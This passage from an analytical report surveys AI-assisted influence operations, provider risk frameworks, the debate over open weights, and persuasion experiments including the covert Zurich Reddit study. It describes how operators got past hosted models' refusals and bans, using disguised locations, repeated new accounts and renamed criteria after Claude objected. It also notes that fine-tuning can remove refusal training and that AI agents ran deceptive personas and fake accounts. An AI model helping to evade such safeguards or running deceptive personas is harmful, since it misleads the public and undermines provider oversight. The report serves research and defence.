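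Country checks also failed to keep operators out. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but people working for Iranian state propaganda bodies disguised their location and registered with foreign phone numbers. They repeatedly mentioned their employers and locations to Claude, which helped Anthropic identify them.

Banned users can easily return, although providers can ban them again with little effort. One operator in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects attempts to open more and has built detectors for that operator's habits. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after being removed. A provider can therefore make a ban more effective by telling its competitors about it.

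These reports cannot show how often the controls succeed, because the companies choose which cases to publish, cannot describe operations they missed, and are unlikely to write a case study about someone who gives up after the first refusal. The reports do show that determined operators can often work around a refusal, and that operators who keep using a hosted model give the provider more evidence. Anthropic's influence cases involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so withholding only its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, would not have stopped those operations.

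### Why nobody can undo a release

A model learns to refuse through training, which makes it more likely to answer certain requests with words such as "I can't help with that". This training adjusts the same parameters that produce every other reply, so anyone who has the parameters can train the model further and make refusals less likely again. Dawkins and colleagues' cheap fine-tuning shows that changing a model's habits can take little work. A base model may never have learned to refuse.

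The developer also loses its other controls, because it cannot ban users' accounts or read their prompts. It can prohibit political deception in the licence, but to enforce that term it would first have to find out who had broken it.

If a hosted model is easy to misuse, its provider can replace it for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the earlier one keeps working on every machine that has it. Hugging Face could disable its page for GPT-4chan, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

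Open-weight models therefore limit how much a hosted provider can prevent by refusing requests. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi described operations that ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post summarised a New York Times investigation into groups that had modified downloadable Chinese models to run fake accounts. If the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate is right, an operator turned away by a hosted provider can switch to an open-weight model less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

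### How developers and regulators classify the risk

Leading developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated models in each category from "low" to "critical". The company had said it would not release a model it rated above "medium", according to Fortune (2025), so a high enough persuasion rating would have prevented a model's release.

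OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these conditions. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political use and its investigations of influence operations.

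Astroturfing fits the last two conditions poorly. Governments and companies were doing it long before language models, and a false campaign usually takes weeks or months, so a platform can remove it while it is still running. But a risk that fails those conditions can still cause serious damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI has a responsibility of its own, even if society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI. He cited the old "critical" level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

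In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory. To study manipulation, its researchers randomly assign people to an AI that tries to steer them or to a comparison without AI, and measure their attitudes before and after.

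That design suits a chatbot that persuades someone through conversation, but a model could score poorly on Google's test and still create a false consensus. It could write one unremarkable sentence against the clinic for each of fifty simulated neighbours. Together, these posts may mislead readers about local opinion, although no single post would persuade anyone.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It introduces a lower warning level for some other risks, but not for manipulation. Google can still sell a model that reaches the critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. It may also publish a model's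 weights if it decides the benefits outweigh the risks. frontierrisk's review of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

European rules have brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. An example framework from the evaluator METR (2025) has four main risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in 2026 partly to comply with the code, uses the same four. Its definition of harmful manipulation explicitly includes influence operations and election interference, so it fits astroturfing better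 than Google's definition does.

But OpenAI attaches few commitments to that definition. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other categories and none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release protects against influence operations better than testing before release. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because the same request for fifty posts may be innocent or deceptive depending on who makes it. The argument does not apply to an open-weight model, because the developer cannot monitor its use.

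### The argument over open weights

Much of the research on simulated participants depends on open-weight models. Orlando and colleagues ran their ten operators on Llama 3.3, and Karouzos and colleagues could trace the loss of variety in Olmo 3 only because its developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A researcher who uses a hosted model may find that the provider has changed or retired it before anyone can repeat the experiment.

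Opponents of open release answer that developers can give researchers access without giving it to everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. That arrangement required long negotiations and covered four organisations. It also lets the developer choose who scrutinises its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

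Open release also helps people who build detectors, since they can generate as many examples as they need. OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the largest GPT-2 model, but acknowledged that publishing its detector would help adversaries evade detection. Defenders benefit most against operators who use a model without fine-tuning it.

Open models can also benefit speakers of smaller languages. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that some models carry over what they learn in one language to another, so people can adapt an open model to a language with little text. Moderators could use such a model to find abuse that existing tools miss, but foreign operators could also use it to write more convincing posts.

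The main argument for open release is that it adds little risk when influence operations are limited by something other than text. OpenAI found that posts from the same machine-written batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and concluded that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. Most of the content in Anthropic's cases also drew little or no genuine engagement.

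A rough calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let *s* be the share of an operation's budget that goes on work a model could do. Let *r*₀ be the fraction of that work's cost that the best available open-weight model already saves, and *r*₁ the fraction that a new one would save. Releasing the new model then saves the operator an extra

*s* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

of the whole budget. Suppose writing takes 20% of the budget, existing models save 60% of its cost and the new one would save 70%. The release saves the operator another 2%. Now suppose the new model can also open and run accounts, so that *s* is 80%, and that it saves half the cost of all this work where older models saved a tenth. The release now saves 32%. These figures are invented, but they show why evidence about text alone cannot settle the question for agents. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials said that agents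 built on Chinese models had handled every stage of some campaigns, including opening the accounts.

Justifying a release by comparison with existing models also has a weakness when every developer does it. Kilcher defended GPT-4chan by pointing to GPT-J, and Google's framework allows a similar comparison with other companies' models. Each release can add little to what is already public, but a series of them can add a great deal. Because nobody can recall a released model, the standard for comparison can only become more permissive. However, a developer that holds back alone mostly sends users to a competitor's model.

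Investigators also lose a source of evidence when a model's weights are open. Anthropic can sometimes see an operation while its organisers are still planning it, before a social media platform has any posts to examine. Supporters of open release can reply that platforms still see the accounts, and that the operators most worth catching already have models of their own.

Withholding another model that can write short posts would now achieve little, because Llama 3 70B has been downloadable since 2024 and readers in the Collective Turing Test could barely tell its threads from real ones. The case for caution is stronger for models that can run a persona for months without supervision, because existing open-weight models may not yet do that reliably. A developer would need to test for that ability before publishing the weights. Google's studies of persuasion and OpenAI's monitoring after release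 would not measure it.

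## Campaigns that have been found

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, social media platforms and journalists exposed dozens of influence operations that used generative AI. In most, people planned the campaign and ran the accounts, and a model wrote some or all of the text. In some, the model also maintained invented identities or replied to other users. In September 2026, US officials described a few campaigns in which AI agents had reportedly taken over the rest of the work, including opening the accounts.

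### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gave investigators a common way to rank influence operations by how far they spread. An operator first posts in one community on one platform. The content breaks out when real users spread it to people outside that community.

| Category | How far the content has gone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | In 2017, some 15,000 tweets accused Polish protesters of astroturfing, then stopped within a couple of hours |
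| Two | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, had hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted to its posts |
| Three | It breaks out on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before news outlets covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | The Los Angeles Times put tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in an article |
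| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent outsider spreads it | WikiLeaks offered to publish emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic National Committee |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The committee's chair resigned after the emails came out |

Nimmo designed the scale for people investigating an operation while it is still running. They can see where a post has spread but not whether it changed anyone's mind, and they seldom know what the operator wanted. In May 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Nimmo at first considered the rallies a success, but came to doubt it because fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up.

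A high category therefore means only that an operation had the chance to influence many people. For example, a politician may repeat its claim in a debate and lose the argument. But a call for violence puts an operation in Category Six even if hardly anyone reads it.

Companies that use the scale don't always keep to its definitions. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that the videos had spread beyond the channels that carried them. Under Nimmo's definition, the operation would be in Category Two.

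### Writing posts and articles

In the simplest operations, a person chose the message and the accounts, and the model wrote the text. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns of this kind that probably came from China. In one, the operators were probably staff at a private company working for provincial governments. They had ChatGPT write comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. In the other, users requested comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform.

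OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres. It put the activity in Category One because most of the posts drew little or no visible response. That finding is a good reason not to attribute Americans' objections to data centres to Chinese accounts.

The table gives six more operations from 2026 reports. Fish Food, Trolling Stone and No Bell are OpenAI's nicknames.

| Operation and source | Who ran it | What the model wrote | Intended audience | Category |
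|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets (Anthropic) | One user who also promoted shops | Batches of 50 tweets praising a minister or attacking the opposition | Kenyans | One |
| LKM Company (Anthropic) | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Readers on six continents | Two |
| Fish Food (OpenAI) | Users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network | Articles, translations and batches of comments | Mainly Russian, English and Spanish speakers | Top of Three |
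| Trolling Stone (OpenAI) | People in several countries, one of them connected to a business for hire in Pakistan | News articles, and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina | Argentinians | Low Four |
| No Bell (OpenAI) | One user, probably in Russia | Long articles praising Russia and criticising Western countries | Readers in sub-Saharan Africa | Low Four |
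| Radio Lengo Songo (Anthropic) | A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui | Radio scripts, briefings and posts | People in the Central African Republic | Four |

LKM Company produced a great deal of text but attracted almost no readers. It set up about 70 fake news sites, gave each one an account on X, and used more than 250 other accounts to comment. It used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite real journalists' work for the rest, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic concluded that the company worked for whoever paid, because the network's politics varied so much, but could not confirm who the clients were.

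Anthropic says it stopped the agency before it could build an audience. But the sites were publishing by September 2025, and the company's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the sites had nearly three months, at least, to find readers.

All three operations in Category Four relied on the audiences of other outlets. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news outlets in Argentina seem to have published some of its articles. Many of No Bell's articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. Russian military intelligence had already used invented journalists in the same way at the Inside Syria Media Center, and the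 model made this method less work. In the Central African Republic, the operator worked through a radio station created in 2017 by the Russian mercenary company Wagner, according to the investigators of All Eyes on Wagner.

In the Fish Food campaign, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets at once, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts, allowing a rare comparison between posts from the same prompt. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The first account had roughly 700 times as many followers, and its tweet had roughly 2,600 times as many views. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but differences in writing quality are unlikely to explain such a large gap in views.

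Figures from China also suggest that volume alone achieves little. ChatGPT had refused to help the user connected to Chinese law enforcement with a plan against Sanae Takaichi. The same user asked it to edit reports on similar operations. According to one report, the user's unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. Officials have good reason to make such reports flattering, so the low figure is believable. The user also claimed that harassment had made some dissidents post less or give up altogether, and an operation can have that effect without a large audience.

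### Keeping up personas and answering people

An influence operation can also use a model to fake an audience. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes a network based in Israel whose pages and Instagram accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists. It targeted eight countries, including France, Iran, Togo and the United States. Clusters of fake accounts sent requests to an AI service, which wrote comments to suit each post. The accounts left these comments mainly under the network's own content to make it look popular and reach more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

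Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It believes the network was a business working for several clients. About 248,000 accounts followed the Instagram accounts and 32,500 followed the pages, but Meta did not separate real followers from fake ones, and the operator had many fake accounts it could use. Much of the automated conversation was the network's own accounts talking to each other. But a small cluster posted about New York's mayoral election in local Facebook groups.

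More elaborate personas did not necessarily attract more followers. A Russian network invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute and gave its fictional analysts matching AI-generated photographs, videos and biographies. The network spent about $6,400 on advertisements, but only about 200 accounts followed its pages.

Some operators care little about gaining a mass following. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a business had run about 100 political personas for paying clients. Claude wrote for the personas and decided when they should like, share or comment on real people's posts. Anthropic said the Breakout Scale alone is not enough to measure operations like this, which try to build relationships and become part of a community. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a measure that also accounts for community integration and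 individual people's exchanges with AI.

The most intrusive operation in Anthropic's 2026 report is only in Category Two, which is a strong argument for such a measure. Anthropic linked the operation to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators gave an agent about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know that AI was involved. The operators also built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from nearly 52,000 archived messages, and grouped targets by characteristics such as age, job, politics and arrest history. Hardly any of this needed to spread beyond the people it concerned, and exposure could put them in danger.

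Anthropic traced an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and also had Claude write testimony on Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The testimony used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. Anthropic's overview describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case Anthropic says it cannot confirm that any of it reached the intended audience. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three, but that rating is a poor measure of the damage if diplomats heard the testimony and believed it came from independent witnesses.

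### Running the operation

Operators have also used models to build the software behind their campaigns. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. With Claude's help, it built dashboards to manage about 1,000 fake X accounts. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to plan messages for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, and fabricated intelligence files on an opposition politician.

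Anthropic found no sign that real communities had taken up the content, and rated the operation Category Two. The operator's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures. Someone also requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, and view counts are poor evidence of real viewers when views can be bought.

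The Bangladeshi operation needed less attention from its operator. One person in Gaibandha District wrote a program that repeatedly prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three false news stories and 15 image descriptions. The stories supported the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024, and were aimed at rural supporters who could not read well. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The software followed fixed steps, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it changed the stories in response to viewers.

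In leaked documents, the Chinese company GoLaxy described a more ambitious system, which it claimed used AI to collect data, profile individual users and write messages tailored to them as part of large campaigns. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the research firm Graphika, that they had not seen compelling evidence of such a campaign. The documents are better evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell than of what it had done.

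The strongest claims that agents ran campaigns autonomously come from a New York Times investigation published on 18 September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, investigators traced agent-run campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

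One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The investigation found that IntelEye had used DeepSeek, a downloadable Chinese model, to run about 1,000 fake accounts ahead of Israel's elections. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, meant to improve detection.

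Sellek's account still confirms that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, which commented on posts to increase engagement, without much success. The dispute is mainly about the purpose. Posting on both sides fits a test in which the opinions didn't matter, but it also fits a commercial operator. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy thought a business with several clients was probably behind a set of X accounts that took contradictory positions on China. Even if IntelEye's purpose was research, its agents commented on real platforms during a political contest.

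The same source weakens the claim that agents did everything, at least in IntelEye's case. The company bought its accounts rather than having agents open them, and only about one in ten worked. Getting working accounts was still a serious obstacle, as it would be for an operation with human writers.

### How much people still do

A month after the New York Times investigation, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. The two findings are compatible because agents can open accounts and coordinate posts while people choose the campaign's target and purpose.

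The Kenyan tweets belong on the first level of the four-level scale that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues use, which is AI-assisted writing. The Israeli network that Meta removed fits the second level, because its software maintained many coordinated accounts. The agent-run campaigns would reach the third if the agents changed their messages or targets as people responded, but the Jerusalem Post gives no example of this. An investigator would need the agents' logs, or a record of the operators' instructions, to tell whether the software adapted by itself or the operators changed the plan.

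The technology may also have spread quickly during 2026. In August, Meta said it had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, and that they still faced human, technical and organisational bottlenecks. Its report did describe systems that could produce and distribute content with little human effort for each post. The report mainly covered the first half of the year, so it may not reflect any campaigns that began or expanded over the summer.

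In several operations, people still supervised other people. Instructions for Trolling Stone required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. The user behind No Bell passed on edits and detailed feedback from a manager. A committee approved content for the MEK-linked operation, even though the operation's agents kept long-term memory files and could work without a person directing each session. The Chinese user told ChatGPT that 300 people in one province were working on influence operations. These arrangements resemble the quotas and reviewers at the Internet Research Agency ten years earlier.

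Operators have started to use models for some of the supervision. The operator in Bangui had Claude write job descriptions, employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a system for scoring articles by staff. The operator then used it to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scores rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Hired workers who do as little as possible had been one of the main problems in running a human operation, and a model that checks their work could reduce that problem even if it writes no posts.

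### More content, but seldom better

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compared nine operations, most of them linked to Russia or China, and found that AI had made them faster and larger but had done little to improve their quality. Falsos Amigos, a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts, republished Chinese state television's articles as its own but left the broadcaster's logo on some images. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its articles sometimes included the instructions given to the model.

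Genuine users rarely responded to any of the nine campaigns, but some of the campaigns may have been widely seen. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting China, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of its videos had no comments, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy thought that fake accounts had written many of the comments on others. The views might also be fake, or people may have watched without responding. French government investigators said CopyCop had very high visibility, although its posts received little engagement.

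The finding about quality is most convincing for the websites, images and videos that make up most of the study. A short comment has far fewer clues than a picture, where a leftover logo is easy to notice, and readers in the Collective Turing Test often mistook machine-written threads for real ones. The comments beneath poor videos were therefore not necessarily as poor as the videos.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment did not detect any loss in the articles' credibility.

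Meta found some form of generative AI in every network it described in August 2026, and called this a clear change from a year earlier. A single AI-generated profile photo was enough to count, so the networks were not necessarily all highly automated. A network in France and Spain promoted pages with patriotic advertisements before adding political posts to them. About 184,000 accounts followed these pages, one of the largest followings in the report. The network spent about $21,400 on advertising, and some of its accounts seem to have come from account farms.

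### What investigators miss

Each company sees a different part of an operation. Anthropic may see someone plan a campaign, but it relies on public sources and other companies to learn what happens after the content is posted. Meta can count accounts and followers, but it usually has to infer from the content whether a model was used. OpenAI found posts from the campaign against Takaichi that did not appear to come from its models.

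When an operator uses models from several providers, no single provider necessarily sees the whole operation. The user behind No Bell, for example, asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini.

All of these sources also depend on operators being caught. Operators are easier to find when they tell a hosted model who employs them or leave a broadcaster's logo on stolen articles. When a provider bans an operation early, it also stops the operation from gaining followers, so the case is recorded as having reached nobody. Known campaigns may therefore be clumsier and less successful than unknown ones.

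Other biases make the threat look greater. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, and that they are not typical of misuse. Operators also exaggerate. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri advertised its Malaysian platform as "military-grade". Rybar's proposals included an African project with a budget of up to $600,000, but OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals.

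The known cases are good evidence that influence operators use language models routinely and that much of what they publish attracts little attention, but weak evidence about a careful operator who runs a downloadable model, pays for established accounts and makes no obvious mistakes. A platform could find that operator's accounts only from how they behave.

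## Whether simulated participants change opinions

Simulated participants might affect opinion by persuading people with arguments, by making one side look more popular than it is, or by making a discussion so hostile or untrustworthy that real people leave it. Researchers have tested persuasion by argument on tens of thousands of people. They know much less about the effects of false popularity, and even less about the effects of damage to the discussion.

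### Persuasion by argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. After conversations that averaged nine minutes, participants had moved about 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. Those who disagreed at the start moved about 15. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

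Most people who open a forum thread read it without replying, so the effect of a single message matters too. Two studies found that one message can change readers' opinions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found smaller shifts, of 2.5 to 4 points, and no clear benefit from conversation over one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' sample was large enough to detect a difference that a smaller experiment could miss.

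The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to focus on evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be persuasive. Appealing to the participant's moral values moved people less than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models for persuasiveness. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. They got better results by training a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift the participant. The language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models and raised the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024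 version of GPT-4o. Models that had already been through a leading company's training gained only about 0.6 points.

An operator therefore doesn't need a leading hosted model to argue well. But the researchers trained their predictor on 56,283 conversations, and they had asked people for their opinions before and after each one. Someone running fake accounts on a forum sees likes and replies, which are a poor substitute for those answers.

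More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opponents by 26.5 points, with 30% of its checkable claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

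Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) ran similar experiments before three national elections. According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), among more than 2,300 Americans, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, those who began on the other side moved about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, as did about one in 25 in the United States (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

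For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They report that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. The participants knew an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so these results do not depend on deception.

Some early evidence suggested that models were especially good at tailoring arguments to individuals. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. Those odds mean that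 GPT-4 did better in 64% of cases, excluding those where the two were equally persuasive. Without the information, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after correcting a calculation error raised the *p*-value from 0.04 to 0.07. Their experiment may have been too small to settle the question, but the much larger British one found only a slight benefit. Studying each target before replying may therefore make a persona only a little more persuasive.

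### Experts, and the cost of disguise

By 2026, models could out-argue professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid several groups to persuade strangers on British policy issues. One group consisted of elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers later let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The table shows the shift in opinion compared with a non-political chat.

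| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

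This matters for simulated participants because they have to pass as people. An account that answered every comment within a second, at more than five times the usual length, would be recognizable as AI, and participants rated the restricted AI as more human. Disguising a model therefore seems to reduce its persuasive effect by nearly a third. The reduction may be smaller on a forum, since long comments are normal in some communities and nobody expects an instant answer. Even a fully restricted model argued as well as a coached champion, and an operator could run thousands of copies.

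The AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A later donation experiment found no remaining effect from either. One conversation can still have a small effect months later, but an operator who wanted a lasting change would probably have to keep returning to the same people.

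### The Zurich experiment

Everyone in those studies had agreed to take part, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people without their consent. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, they award it a delta (∆).

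*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short report, describes how semi-automated accounts joined the discussion. For each selected post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned to one of three conditions. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments in total.

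| Comments | Share that received a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, given only the post | 16.8% |
| AI, also given the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| AI fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas | 9.0% |
| Human users' direct replies to posts | 2.7% |

These figures exaggerate what a typical simulated participant could do, because the human figure includes every hurried reply, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. A fairer comparison is with experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI still did better than about 96% of them when it had only the post, and better than 98% when it also had the poster's details.

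The team also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because somebody later deleted them. If none of those posts had produced a delta, and the three conditions were about the same size, the overall AI rate would fall from roughly 15% to 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. Deletions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The false identities are harder to discount. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Their arguments may have been persuasive because of this invented personal experience. Honest human users couldn't invent experience, so the experiment partly compared accounts that lied with people who mostly told the truth. That makes it a poor measure of how well models reason,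 though a real influence operation would also lie.

Posters also award deltas as a public courtesy, in a forum where they have asked for counterarguments. The team did not check what posters believed a month later. The fine-tuned model scored lower, which suggests that sounding like the community did not make comments more convincing, but that condition used only GPT-4o, while the others used three models.

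The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told members on 26 April, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The forum banned AI comments, its members had not consented, and the software had inferred personal details from their posting histories. The researchers answered that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, but they later apologised.

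Responsibility for the study is still in dispute. The team wrote in its report that the university's ethics committee approved it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's account that the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and obey Reddit's rules. The university also says the lead researcher left before starting the study. The moderators say the committee nevertheless gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

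The university at first refused the moderators' request to block publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then threatened legal action (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), and the researchers abandoned formal publication. The university told Research Live that they did so "of their own accord" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Other researchers therefore have a short summary and many of the comments, but not a full account of the method.

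That is a loss, because this was one of the few tests of covert persuasion on a working platform. But the researchers could have asked the moderators, who said they were happy to help with studies when approached first.

### False consensus

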